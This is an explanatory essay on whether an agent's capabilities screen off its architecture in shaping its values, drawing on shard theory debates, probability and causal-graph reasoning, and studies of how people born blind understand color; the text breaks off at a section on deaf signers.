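# Do an agent's capabilities screen off its architecture in shaping what it comes to value?

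## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Value formation is the process by which an agent, whether a person, an animal or a trained computer program, comes to prefer some outcomes to others. Accounts differ over how much the learner's structure contributes and how much its experience does. A value, or preference, is a lasting influence on what an agent chooses, as opposed to what it knows. A capability is what an agent can perceive, learn or do, described without saying how the agent does it. Architecture, or implementation, is the physical or computational structure that produces a capability, such as a brain region, a wiring pattern, a type of network or the weights a network starts from. Hearing, for example, is a capability that one architecture produces with an inner ear, auditory nerve and auditory cortex, and another produces with a microphone and a computer.

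On one view, architecture affects an agent's values almost entirely through the capabilities it provides. If two agents can see, hear, remember and learn the same things, find the same things rewarding, and grow up in the same surroundings, they should come to want much the same things, however different they are inside. Philosophers of science describe the statistical side of this view by saying that capabilities "screen off" architecture from values, which means that someone who already knows what an agent can do will not predict its values any better by looking at how it works.

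### A dog's brain and a human life

The claim took this form in an argument comparing the values of humans and dogs. In June 2024, a recent cognitive science graduate posted an essay on LessWrong, a forum with many AI safety readers, asking whether shard theory, a theory of value formation, holds for humans. The author particularly doubted its claim that a brain's structure makes little difference to the values it develops. People vary a good deal in what they like, but their tastes are far closer to one another's than to a dog's. Although dogs are fairly intelligent and have most of the same brain parts as humans, the author argued that a dog with a human's experiences would probably still end up with quite different values.

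Martin Randall, a commenter, thought the supposition barely coherent. Randall argued that having a tail and a sharp nose is already part of a dog's experience, and that humans don't value chasing their tails because they have none, which explains the difference without brain anatomy. A dog's brain connected to a human nose also wouldn't develop as a dog's brain does, since the area that handles smell would not grow as large. Randall added that someone else could just as easily assert the opposite outcome, and the thought experiment would give no way of choosing between them.

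In *All of Rishika's Comments + Replies*, Rishika then considered a cleaner case, a human with a dog's brain. Randall had offered arguing persuasively as a common human value that comes from experience, such as a child talking a parent into another cookie. Rishika answered that a brain without the human circuitry for language would probably never learn to speak, let alone argue.

Randall agreed that this creature's values would differ from a human being's, and gave two reasons. Dogs and people need different diets, so their brains probably have different built-in responses to taste and smell, and a child with a dog's responses would grow attached to different foods. The dog's brain would also be able to do less. To separate the two effects, Randall imagined another hybrid with a human body and human reward responses but otherwise the brain of a dog. Its values would still differ from ours,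 since it might never learn to read, for example, and so never come to value reading. But Randall thought the brain would explain little beyond such differences in ability, because "once you learn an agent's capabilities, this largely screens off its brain architecture." The hybrid should have values much like those of a disabled human being with similar cognitive abilities. To the extent that deafness influences values, it should do so equally whether the defect is in the ear or the brain. Randall expected the same of people who grow up unable to walk, whether the cause is in the brain or elsewhere in the body.

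### How shard theory gets from rewards to values

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), developed shard theory. *Shard Theory*, an index of LessWrong posts on the subject, dates the theory's main statement to 4 September 2022. Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. First, the fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, starts out close to random, although genes may lay out the large-scale plan. Second, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next and corrects itself when it is wrong, which machine learning researchers call self-supervised learning. Third, the brain learns by reinforcement. Genetically specified circuits in the brainstem and midbrain mark some outcomes as rewarding or punishing, and a reward makes the thoughts and actions that led to it more likely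 in similar situations. This built-in response is called a reinforcement signal, and an occasion on which it strengthens something is a reinforcement event.

Pope stated the assumption about wiring more carefully in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. The genes specify how each of the brain's many cortices starts, but Pope thinks this specification carries little information about behavior. The genes hardwire the circuitry for a heartbeat and, he guesses, the flinch from pain, but not an understanding of language.

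Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. The hungry baby happens to sip and tastes sugar. A simple circuit responds, and the response strengthens whatever the baby's brain was just doing, roughly "if there is a pouch in front of me, reach for it." At this stage the baby has only a reflex. Later, after learning to predict its surroundings, it has a rough model of the room that can represent juice out of sight. One day it turns around, finds the pouch behind it and drinks, which strengthens turning around in situations where the model puts juice behind the baby. Over many such events the baby accumulates a bundle of tendencies that all steer toward juice, which Pope and Turner call a shard. The shard steers toward juice rather than the firing of the sugar circuit because the computations that the reward strengthened involved juice.

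Any learner that can taste sugar, find a pouch and remember where it was could go through this sequence, whether or not it has neurons. Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, stated this implication in December 2022, when he reduced shard theory to nine theses. One thesis is that value formation depends heavily on path, meaning the order of a learner's experiences, and is "relatively architecture independent." Chan's example compares a transformer with a convolutional network. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, weighs each part of its input against the other parts. A convolutional network passes small filters across its input, usually an image, so it detects the same local pattern wherever it appears. According to Chan, if both networks are large enough and receive the same training data in the same order, they should arrive at qualitatively similar values.

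Chan reported this thesis without endorsing it. He called it very controversial because many machine learning researchers want to design networks with the right built-in leanings so that they develop more humanlike values. He was undecided himself, because different designs often reach comparable capabilities at a similar scale, but small networks of different types can learn the same arithmetic by different internal methods.

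Randall came to think the wording was misleading as well, at least outside AI. On Randall's reading, architecture independence holds only when capabilities and reinforcement signals are held constant. Two networks in one laboratory can nearly meet that condition because the same programmer writes the reward for both, but a dog and a human are far from meeting it.

### Which arrows the claim allows

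A causal diagram can represent the dispute. One arrow runs from architecture to reinforcement signals, because the brain contains the circuits that respond to sugar or pain. Another runs from architecture to capabilities. Signals, capabilities and the surrounding world each have an arrow to reinforcement events. The world is included because a person can't learn to love swimming without water, for example. A last arrow runs from reinforcement events to values.

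In effect, Randall claims that the diagram is complete or nearly complete. If the signals and the surrounding world are held fixed, architecture can affect values only through capabilities. Architecture can still matter a great deal. Randall said explicitly that it can be causally upstream of values, and that the thesis is about values, not skills such as walking. Critics of shard theory have cited evidence that values are partly heritable, but this counts against Randall's version only if genes affect values by some route other than the signals and the capabilities.

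An inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to generalize in one way rather than another from the same data, would be a way for architecture to shape values without going through capabilities. Suppose two children have the same abilities, experiences and rewards, including praise for sharing a toy with a small cousin. One becomes inclined to share with relatives, and the other with anyone smaller. If this difference comes from how their brains started out, architecture has affected their values directly.

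Pope accepts that there are arrows of this kind. In the AXRP interview, Filan asked him whether prediction and reinforcement account for all human learning within a lifetime, and he said they account for most of it. He thought that physical features of the brain probably influence values too. Some brain regions lie closer together than others, which makes some computations easier to represent. Neurons are also noisy, and research on artificial networks links noise during training to how a network generalizes afterward. He also mentioned infants' tendency to look at faces, which is neither a reward nor a prediction but changes what the infant learns about. This tendency could still fit the diagram as an influence on which events take place.

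Pope thinks the direct arrow is weak because he thinks inductive biases come largely from data. He described an experiment in which researchers trained a deep network to tell whether points on a plane lay inside a circle of radius one. After training, small changes to the network's weights mostly widened or narrowed the whole circle rather than creating a bump around a single point. The network had learned from its data to generalize in circles. Pope expects the same of brains, and he adds that blind people, and people who have lived with one hemisphere since shortly after birth, differ little from anyone else in values or behavior. The circle experiment is limited evidence about brains, however. A learner can acquire some biases from data and keep others that it began with, and a task with only one simple shape is poorly suited to revealing those initial biases.

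*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an assessment from a training program for alignment researchers, raises this worry about people specifically. It tentatively accepts that people acquire their values by learning within a lifetime, but grants that evolution may have left many "hacks" in the brain's inductive biases that would be hard to reproduce in machines. It also attributes the behavior of an agent trained by reinforcement to its starting point, learning algorithm, order of training and environment. A network's starting weights are part of its architecture, so someone can accept most of shard theory and still expect architecture to affect an agent's values in ways that couldn't be inferred from its capabilities.

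Pope himself recounted an experiment that exposes another difficulty with the diagram. Researchers sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, though they had never been rewarded for doing so. Pope's explanation, which he shares with the researcher Steven Byrnes, is that the genes build a predictor of salty taste, that the predictor becomes linked to whatever the rat's world model associates with salt, and that another inherited circuit makes this thing attractive when the body needs salt. Here architecture changes what the animal pursues without any reinforcement event in between. One could count the salt circuit as another reinforcement signal, and Pope does regard it as close to ordinary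 reinforcement learning. But a reinforcement signal in the original sense strengthens what led up to it, and this one did not. A passing appetite for salt may not amount to a value, but the experiment does show that the diagram's categories are not sharply separated.

### Screening off as a statement about probability

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach was the first to state the underlying idea precisely, in a 1956 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains that he was concerned with correlations between simultaneous events. He held that if X and Y occur together more often than they would if they were independent, so that P(X and Y) > P(X) × P(Y), they have an earlier common cause, and the correlation vanishes given that cause. For example, if two lamps go out at once because a fuse has blown, someone who already knows about the fuse learns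 nothing more about one lamp by checking the other.

For values the definition runs as follows. Let A stand for an agent's architecture, C for its capabilities and V for its having some value. C screens off A from V when

P(V | C, A) = P(V | C).

The left side is the probability of the value given both the capabilities and the architecture, and the right side is the probability given the capabilities alone. If the two are equal, learning A doesn't change the probability of V once C is known. Randall's version also conditions on the reinforcement signals S and the surrounding world W, so in full it is P(V | C, S, W, A) = P(V | C, S, W).

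The equation follows from the diagram. *D-separation*, a tutorial on causal graphs, gives the general rule that when a set of variables separates X from Y in the graph, X and Y are independent given that set in every probability distribution the graph can represent. Every path from architecture to values in Randall's diagram passes through signals or capabilities, so fixing both blocks every path. If only the capabilities are fixed, the path through the signals stays open, so two equally able animals can have different tastes in food without contradicting the claim.

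In Reichenbach's own cases, the screening event, such as the fuse, comes before the two correlated events. Capabilities come between the architecture that produces them and the agent's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* sets out a theory under which an event causes a later one if it raises the later one's probability and no earlier or simultaneous event screens it off. Being screened off by something that happens afterward does not disqualify a cause, so architecture remains a cause of values even if the screening-off claim is entirely true.

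Numbers make the equation easier to use. Suppose that 90% of agents with architecture 1 acquire some capability, and 20% of agents with architecture 2. Suppose also that a certain value forms in 70% of agents that have the capability and in 30% of those that lack it, whatever their architecture. With a thousand agents of each kind:

| | Have the capability | Of these, hold the value | Lack the capability | Of these, hold the value | Total holding the value |
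|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture 1 | 900 | 630 | 100 | 30 | 660 |
| Architecture 2 | 200 | 140 | 800 | 240 | 380 |

The value appears in 66% of one group and 38% of the other, so architecture is a useful predictor for anyone who knows nothing else. But among agents with the capability, the rate is 70% in both groups, and among those without it, the rate is 30% in both. The 28-point gap equals the 70-point difference in how often the capability appears multiplied by the 40-point difference the capability makes (0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28).

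If the value instead forms in only 50% of capable agents with architecture 2, and nothing else changes, then 100 of those 200 agents hold it instead of 140. Screening off now fails, because the rate among capable agents is 70% under one architecture and 50% under the other. Yet the total for architecture 2 drops only from 38% to 34%, which a survey of the whole population could easily miss, so the test should compare agents with the same capability. That comparison also gives a meaning to Randall's "largely," since the remaining gap between architectures, 20 points here, can be anything from zero upward.

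Philosophers of biology have had a similar argument. In 1984 Robert Brandon proposed that an organism's traits screen off its genes from its reproductive success. This means that among organisms with the same traits, differences in genes no longer go with differences in the number of offspring. *Screening-off and The Levels of Selection* (1995) judged the attempt "suggestive but ultimately unsuccessful" and offered a revision. Christopher Hitchcock asked whether screening off, even where it holds, shows that explanations should cite traits rather than genes, and Brandon defended his position in *Discussion* (1997). Hitchcock's question also applies to minds. A person's capabilities might be enough to predict their values, even if the best explanation of how they came to have those capabilities, and so those values, still begins with the brain.

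### How much to count as a capability

The equation becomes true by definition if C is rich enough. Suppose "capabilities" covers every fact about how an agent learns, including how quickly it forgets, which cues it notices first and how it generalizes from three examples. Two agents that match on all of this can differ in architecture only in ways that don't affect learning, so those differences won't make their values differ. In the extreme case, C is so detailed that only one architecture fits it, and anyone who knows C already knows A.

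Defenders of the claim will be most tempted to stretch the term "capability" when it comes to inductive bias. If two equally skilled agents have different values, a defender can always say that their capabilities differed after all, because one of them had the capability to generalize in its own particular way. Defenders can do the same with signals by treating any unexplained preference as evidence of a hidden reward circuit. If both moves are allowed, the claim is compatible with any result.

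Describing capabilities too broadly causes the opposite problem. "Can hear" applies both to a person who follows conversation in a noisy room and to a person who detects only loud, low sounds. If their values differ, that is no evidence that architecture affects values directly, because their capabilities also differ.

A usable test has to define the capability as something a task can measure, such as detecting tones, understanding sentences or recognizing a face. The task must not indirectly measure the value in question, and more than one architecture must be able to pass it. Inductive biases then count as part of the architecture, and the claim that they matter little to values becomes falsifiable. The test also needs evidence for the reward responses that is independent of the preference they are supposed to explain.

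Randall's sentence also does not specify when the agent has the capabilities, and the natural reading, that it means current capabilities, cannot be right. A woman who lost her hearing at forty and another who was deaf from birth could have the same results on a hearing test today. For four decades, music, gossip and her mother's voice could be part of the first woman's reinforcement events. If she misses music and the other woman has no interest in it, their present capabilities do not predict the difference, but shard theory can explain it. The relevant C is the record of what an agent could do while its values were forming. Because the order of experiences also matters in shard theory, the record has to include when the agent gained and lost each ability.

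### Knowing and wanting

Much of the evidence about architecture concerns what people know. A concept is what an agent knows about a kind of thing, and researchers measure it by asking people to sort items, judge similarities, draw inferences or give explanations. An agent's preferences show in what it chooses or will give up to get something. The screening-off claim can therefore be made about concepts or about values, and either version could be true without the other.

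Shard theory itself gives a reason to separate what an agent understands from what it values. In the juice example, the baby learns its model of the room through prediction and its attachment to juice through reinforcement. Prediction errors correct every learner toward the same facts, so two very different brains might well converge on the same understanding of where juice comes from. Reinforcement has no comparable standard of correctness. Two brains with the same understanding could want the juice to different degrees, depending on how each responds to sugar and what each happened to be doing when the reward came.

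Pope described a case in which a language model has a concept but doesn't use it to decide. After general training, language models often contain a representation of whether one sentence logically follows from another. Researchers then train the model further to answer that question. With some sets of training examples, the model bases its answers on how many words the two sentences share and doesn't use the better representation. Two models could therefore have the same concept and decide by different cues. According to Pope, the training examples determine which cue a model uses, so the case is not evidence that architecture has an effect. It is, however, a good reason not to infer a model's choices from what it knows.

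If values attach to concepts, as in shard theory, then an agent can hardly value something it has no concept of, so an architecture that prevents it from forming the concept also prevents the value. But agents that share a concept may still differ in how much they value the thing. For example, if people born blind sort color words as sighted people do, that supports the claim about concepts but doesn't show whether the two groups care about color to the same degree.

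### What would count as a test

The most obvious comparison is between agents that reach the same capability with different architectures, such as a person who speaks fluently with one hemisphere and a person who does so with two, or a transformer and a convolutional network that perform equally well. If capabilities screen off architecture, the agents' values should match, given the same rewards and surroundings. A lasting difference would be evidence that architecture affects values directly, provided that the reward signals were the same. This is hard to establish in a brain, but easier in an artificial network, where the researcher can write the reward.

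The reverse test compares agents with similar hardware but different capabilities. A child with an eye disease, for example, starts out with much the same brain as a sighted sibling. If the two came to value different things, that would show that the capability matters. Finding no difference would suggest that sight has little to do with the values in question. Architecture can't shape values through a capability that doesn't affect them, so the case would reveal almost nothing about screening off. Pope's remark about the values of blind people concerns a case where no difference is found. He uses it to argue that people can learn morality from widely varying kinds of experience, which may be true but is a different claim.

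Randall's deafness prediction is the sharpest of the tests because it compares the same loss from different causes, which can be peripheral (damage to the ear or its nerve) or central (damage to the brain). If two people can hear the same things and lost the rest of their hearing at the same age, the claim predicts that their values won't differ according to the cause. Such people are hard to match, because an injury to the ear can take away hearing alone, but an injury to the brain seldom does. Someone whose auditory cortex is damaged may also have trouble with speech, memory or attention. Any difference in values might then come from these further losses. Since they are differences in capability, a difference in values that came from them would not count against the claim.

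Matching agents on capability can also create a difference in values where architecture has no direct effect on them. Suppose a certain brain injury makes it hard to acquire language, and a few children with the injury acquire it anyway because their parents spent years teaching them. If a researcher compares these children with uninjured children whose language is equally good, more of the injured children will have devoted parents. Devoted parents also shape values, so the injured children may turn out more patient or fonder of books. A researcher who matched only for language would wrongly attribute that difference to the injury.

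## What people born blind know about color and appearance

Blindness from birth removes one capability and can leave the others intact. Philosophers used it in thought experiments about where knowledge comes from long before psychologists studied it. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that people get their simplest ideas, such as the idea of yellow, only through the senses. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, recount his argument that no explanation could make a blind person understand light or color. The blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still think that "yellow" referred to how the flower feels. Locke thought a blind person could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description, having felt other shapes before, but not its color.

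In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman published *Language and Experience*, a book about language learning in blind children, including a girl called Kelli. At four, she knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. She could have learned these facts as Locke imagined, by repeating what adults told her. But she also knew that people can perceive color only with their eyes, so she did not make the marigold mistake. Young blind children also understood that physical things, unlike mental things, have colors, and that someone can look without seeing.

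One child can show that such knowledge is possible without sight, but not how common or detailed it is. Knowing which sense detects color is also only part of understanding color. Later researchers therefore tested groups of blind adults.

### Sorting animals without seeing them

Kim and colleagues chose animals because they have a stable size, shape, skin texture and color, and because most blind people have never touched a rhinoceros or a shark. They tested 20 people blind from birth at a 2016 convention of the National Federation of the Blind, and 20 sighted people of similar age and education. Another 35 sighted people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants worked only from the animals' names, in Braille or print.

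In one task, blind and sighted participants ordered animals by size or height. The two groups' average orders were nearly the same, although individual blind participants drew fewer distinctions. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants bigger than rhinos. Both groups put elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently put bears above cows.

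In the main task, participants sorted 30 animals into piles three times, by shape, by skin texture and by color. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile. They compared the groups' resulting similarity tables using Spearman's rho, a correlation that equals 1 when two tables rank all the pairs in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They also compared each participant with the sighted group as a whole.

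The last column of the results below gives Simpson's index, a measure of how easily sighted people put each feature into words. It is roughly the chance that two words drawn at random from everyone's descriptions of an animal's pile are the same. If twenty people each used one word and split evenly between "gray" and "brown," the index would be 0.47, which is the average for color.

| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group (rho) | Average sighted person with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Ease of description |
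|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The gap between individual blind and sighted people was small enough to be due to chance for shape, but very large for color. The blind participants also disagreed with one another about color. Sighted people sorted animals into white, pink, black and gray piles, but the blind group's sorting had no such piles.

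Blind and sighted people agreed least about color and most about shape. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them. If they did, they should know most about color, which is easiest for sighted people to describe. Sighted participants usually described color in a word or two, while their descriptions of shape were long and varied.

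Kim and colleagues proposed that blind people work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers without hearing anyone describe a robin. Color seldom follows from kind, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

The blind participants' mistakes are good evidence for this proposal. When asked whether various animals had skin, scales, feathers or fur, 30% of them said elephants had fur and 50% said hippos did, as one would expect from people reasoning that these are land mammals. More than 95% of sighted participants said skin. Blind people were more likely than sighted people to say that sharks have scales (55% against 20%), correctly, since sharks have fine scales that are hard to see. In another task, participants picked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear had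 the most different shape. Most sighted people chose the wolf, but 63% of blind people chose the gorilla, apparently judging by kinship rather than outline.

Kim and colleagues could not rule out Locke's explanation entirely. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect the word to a memory of white, while a blind person can only connect it to other words, which may make the fact harder to remember. Some of the disagreement may also come from blind participants having had less experience with animals in general. They rated the animals as less familiar than sighted participants did, and the two groups sorted the animals differently by diet, which is not a visual feature.

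### Whether people mention that elephants are gray

The case against learning from description depends on people mentioning the colors they find easy to name. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical*, checked this in a 750-million-word collection of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the color that speakers mentioned most often was not the animal's usual color, and only a quarter of all the color mentions were of the usual one. People mention that an elephant is white more readily than that it is gray, because listeners already expect gray. A blind person who learned colors from such talk would hear inconsistent descriptions and would probably give inconsistent answers, as the blind participants did.

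Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* that many of the unusual colors came from exceptions, brand names and cartoons, such as black sheep, the Red Lion Hotel and the Pink Panther. When blind participants named the colors of their piles, they still gave the usual color more often than an unusual one, so they were not simply repeating the most common pairings. A listener who hears "this crow is white" can also infer that crows are normally another color.

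This is a good answer to the idea that people learn colors by counting which words occur together. It does less to answer Ostarek and colleagues' main criticism, that how easily a color can be named is a poor guide to how often people mention it. The low agreement on color is therefore weaker evidence against learning from description than it first appeared. The mistakes about fur and gorillas are stronger evidence, because a person is unlikely to have learned from sighted people's descriptions that elephants are furry.

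Ostarek and colleagues also called the inference account circular, since blind people have to learn the kinds too, probably from what others say. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, a reply to a separate letter, accept that language may teach people the kinds but argue that it conveys appearance indirectly. Someone who has learned that birds have feathers, and which animals are birds, does not need to be told that each species has feathers. The two accounts are closer than the exchange suggests, and Ostarek and colleagues think that description and inference depend on each other.

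The separate letter, by Molly Lewis and colleagues, tested a program that learns the meanings of words from the words that appear near them in large bodies of text. The program recovered some information about how animals look. But blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the program on every feature, and the program made errors that no participant made, such as attributing feathers to goldfish.

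### Bananas, stop signs and imaginary gems

These findings concerned particular animals, but Locke's deeper claim was that blind people could not understand color itself. In 2021 Kim, Bedny and colleagues tested that claim in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, with 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. Barratt (2021) describes the three experiments in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. The researchers first asked participants for a common color of each of 54 objects. As with the animals, blind participants agreed less on the answers than sighted participants did. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted participants.

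The researchers then asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same color. Some of the objects were natural, such as strawberries. Others were artifacts, some with a color that serves a purpose, such as stop signs, and some without, such as books. Both groups thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match in color, and that two books were less likely to. A control question asked whether two people would use an object for the same purpose. Both groups gave higher ratings to artifacts than to natural things, so they were not just assuming that natural things are alike in every respect.

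The second experiment used invented objects, because blind people might have learned that stop signs are the same color by hearing about stop signs. Participants imagined exploring a remote island whose people had, among other things, green gems that supplied power and a yellow device for spraying odorless chemicals around the home. After learning the color of one object, they judged whether another of the same kind would share it. Blind and sighted participants again made the same distinctions. With real objects, blind participants had drawn a slightly weaker contrast between natural things and ordinary artifacts, but with invented objects they did not. The earlier difference probably came from what people knew about particular objects, since the two groups' general expectations seem to have been the same.

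The third experiment asked participants to explain why things have the colors they do. About a third of each group said that natural things just are that color, and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For artifacts like stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility. The groups differed more on artifacts whose color serves no purpose, where they mentioned taste or style at rates of 64% and 44%. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who thought polar bears were black and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. Sighted people would give a different color, but the explanation is a sensible account of what a color might do for an animal.

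The results are close to the reverse of Locke's expectation that blind people would pick up the facts about color but not understand it. Bedny concluded in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021): "Talking to people conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts." The reason is probably similar to the one for the animals. A blind person can know that bananas are yellow only by hearing and remembering that isolated fact. But a general idea of how fruit grows implies that fruits of one kind tend to look alike, and people learn that idea from many conversations that have nothing to do with color. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, extended the test to judgments of how colorful things are.

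These experiments show that a person can reason well about the causes and uses of color without having seen any. None of them tests whether blind people know what yellow looks like, so a defender of Locke can still argue that they don't.

It is less clear when people acquire this understanding. In Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021), Bedny hypothesizes that blind people gain it casually through conversation and reading. Sighted children might start earlier, before they use language, and blind children might catch up after they learn to talk. Tests of adults cannot show whether this happens or whether both groups learn at the same pace.

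### Knowing a color without using it

Blind people who know an object's color may still give it little weight. Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007) asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar common objects were. Kim and colleagues (2019), describing that study, report that the two groups' judgments correlated at more than 0.88, but that blind people were less likely to consider color, even those who correctly said that bananas are yellow. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the blind participants named the colors of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use color to sort the items into groups.

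As with the language model in Pope's example, having a concept did not mean using it to decide. This is probably because blind people seldom need to know a fruit's color. A sighted shopper uses color to find the lemons and to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one, while a blind shopper uses shape, firmness and smell.

Some associations with color don't depend entirely on sight. Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow, for no obvious reason. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who became blind early in life make the same judgment, though less strongly. Language may therefore pass on some of the association, and visual experience may add to it.

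Speed and colleagues also looked for differences in the other senses. They asked 17 Dutch speakers who had been blind since early childhood and 17 sighted speakers to rate 100 nouns, such as "alligator" and "sandpaper," from 0 to 5 on how much people experience each thing through each of six senses. Blind participants rated the role of vision almost as highly as sighted participants did (4.09 against 4.36, a difference that could be due to chance). They rated touch higher than sighted participants did (3.35 against 2.74), in every category except animals.

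The researchers asked about people in general because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise give vision a zero. The similar ratings for vision therefore show that blind people know how others encounter things, but not that vision plays the same part in their own concepts. The higher ratings for touch are more informative, because they seem to reflect the participants' own experience even though the question didn't ask about it.

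*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted* (Mamus, Speed and colleagues, 2025) used a task that depends less on words. Thirty Turkish speakers blind from birth or early childhood and 30 sighted speakers had six seconds to convey a word by gesture alone. Blind participants gestured for fewer of the animals and of the large objects, such as bridges, but the groups did not reliably differ on things people handle. Blind participants also traced outlines in the air far less often. To convey a spoon, sighted people mimed eating with it, while blind people more often formed its hollow shape with their hands.

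Gestures may be a poor measure of blind people's concepts, because people who have never seen others gesture may have less practice at it. But the same participants also listed typical features of each thing, and these lists showed a similar pattern. The two groups gave about the same number of perceptual features overall, but blind participants mentioned colors and the sizes of animals less often, and animal sounds and the shapes of objects more often. For example, sighted people described a lion as yellow, while blind people said at most that something was colorful.

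If blind people explore the world by hand, they might associate the verb "to see" with handling things. Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, tested this by having 25 early-blind and 25 sighted people memorize phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar" with their hands either resting on a table or held behind their backs. Both groups remembered the "take" phrases less well with their hands behind their backs, presumably because the posture interfered with imagining the action. Dutriaux and Bottini predicted that it would also impair memory for the "see" phrases, but only in blind people. It did affect only the blind group, but it improved their recall. This suggests that blind people connect such verbs with the hands in some way, but it is weak support for a theory that predicted the opposite effect.

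Differences may also arise in how people search their memory. Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau (2026), in *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, reanalyzed recordings of 22 Italian speakers blind from birth and 26 sighted speakers, who had each spent a minute describing the meaning of a word. A language-processing model converted each growing description into a position in a space where similar meanings lie close together. The researchers measured the jump from each position to the next and called it long if it was at or above the median for that description. With p as the share of long jumps, they calculated the entropy

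H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and took higher values to mean a less predictable search. Sighted people had higher entropy for abstract words, especially emotions, than for concrete ones. Blind people showed no such general difference, and "penguin" had higher entropy for them than "justice" or "worry." Toro-Hernández and colleagues infer that blind people learn about penguins much as everyone learns about justice, largely through language.

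However, the formula gives some reason for doubt. About half the jumps in any description are at or above its own median, so p is close to one half whatever the person said. Unless some jumps are exactly equal, a description with four jumps has an entropy of 1 and one with three has 0.92. As published, the measure therefore depends mostly on the number of jumps in a description and little on how predictable they are.

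Earlier work on the same recordings supports the conclusion better. According to Toro-Hernández and colleagues, Lenci and colleagues (2013) found that blind people's descriptions mentioned fewer perceptual properties and more associated objects and events than sighted people's. Canessa and colleagues (2021) found that blind people's pace in producing properties differed less between concrete and abstract words than sighted people's did.

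### What blindness varies

Blind and sighted people differ more in a capability, sight, than in architecture. Among the blind participants in Dutriaux and Bottini's experiment, the most common cause of blindness was retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retina in babies born early, and most of the other causes also lay in the eye or optic nerve. Their brains probably started out much like sighted people's, although brain imaging shows that the visual cortex takes on other work in people who grow up blind. The agreement between the groups is therefore little evidence about architecture. It is much better evidence that people can learn how color works without sight, since they can gain most of the same causal knowledge through conversation and reasoning. They mainly miss details that don't follow from anything else they know.

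Blind people who knew that bananas are yellow still gave color less weight than sighted people did. The screening-off claim allows for differences that come from practice in using a capability, and sight is a capability that gives people years of practice at using color to find and choose things. Screening off would appear to fail if the capability were defined as being able to say what color a fruit is. Seeing the fruit and hearing about it would then be two implementations of one capability, and these blind people would match sighted people on it while still giving color less weight.

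The evidence is also about concepts rather than preferences. Participants sorted, rated, described and remembered things, but no experiment asked them to choose one thing over another or give anything up to get it. Locke's defender can still say that people born blind don't know what yellow looks like, and that may matter more for what people prefer than for what they know about color. A person who loves a certain blue probably loves the way it looks, and understanding why stop signs are red doesn't replace seeing a color.

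## Deaf children with and without early language

Blind people learn much of what they know about color from conversation. Deafness can cut a child off from conversation, but a deaf child can learn a sign language by eye, and sign languages are full languages. Whether a deaf child learns one early depends mostly on the parents. According to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017), 5–10% of deaf children are born to deaf parents who sign. These children, called native signers, see a complete language from birth. The rest have hearing parents who don't sign, and few of those parents become fluent. Many of their children get a usable language only at school, or after receiving a hearing aid or a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve directly. Those who learn to sign after their early years are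 called late signers.

Comparing native and late signers provides a natural experiment. Neither group can hear normally, but native signers could take part in conversation years earlier. If a kind of knowledge depends on hearing, both groups should lack it, and if it depends on early language, only the late signers should. Psychologists have mostly tested theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own thoughts and wishes and act on them. This is still conceptual knowledge, but it has more to do with how people treat each other than knowing the color of a banana does.

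### Where will Sally look?

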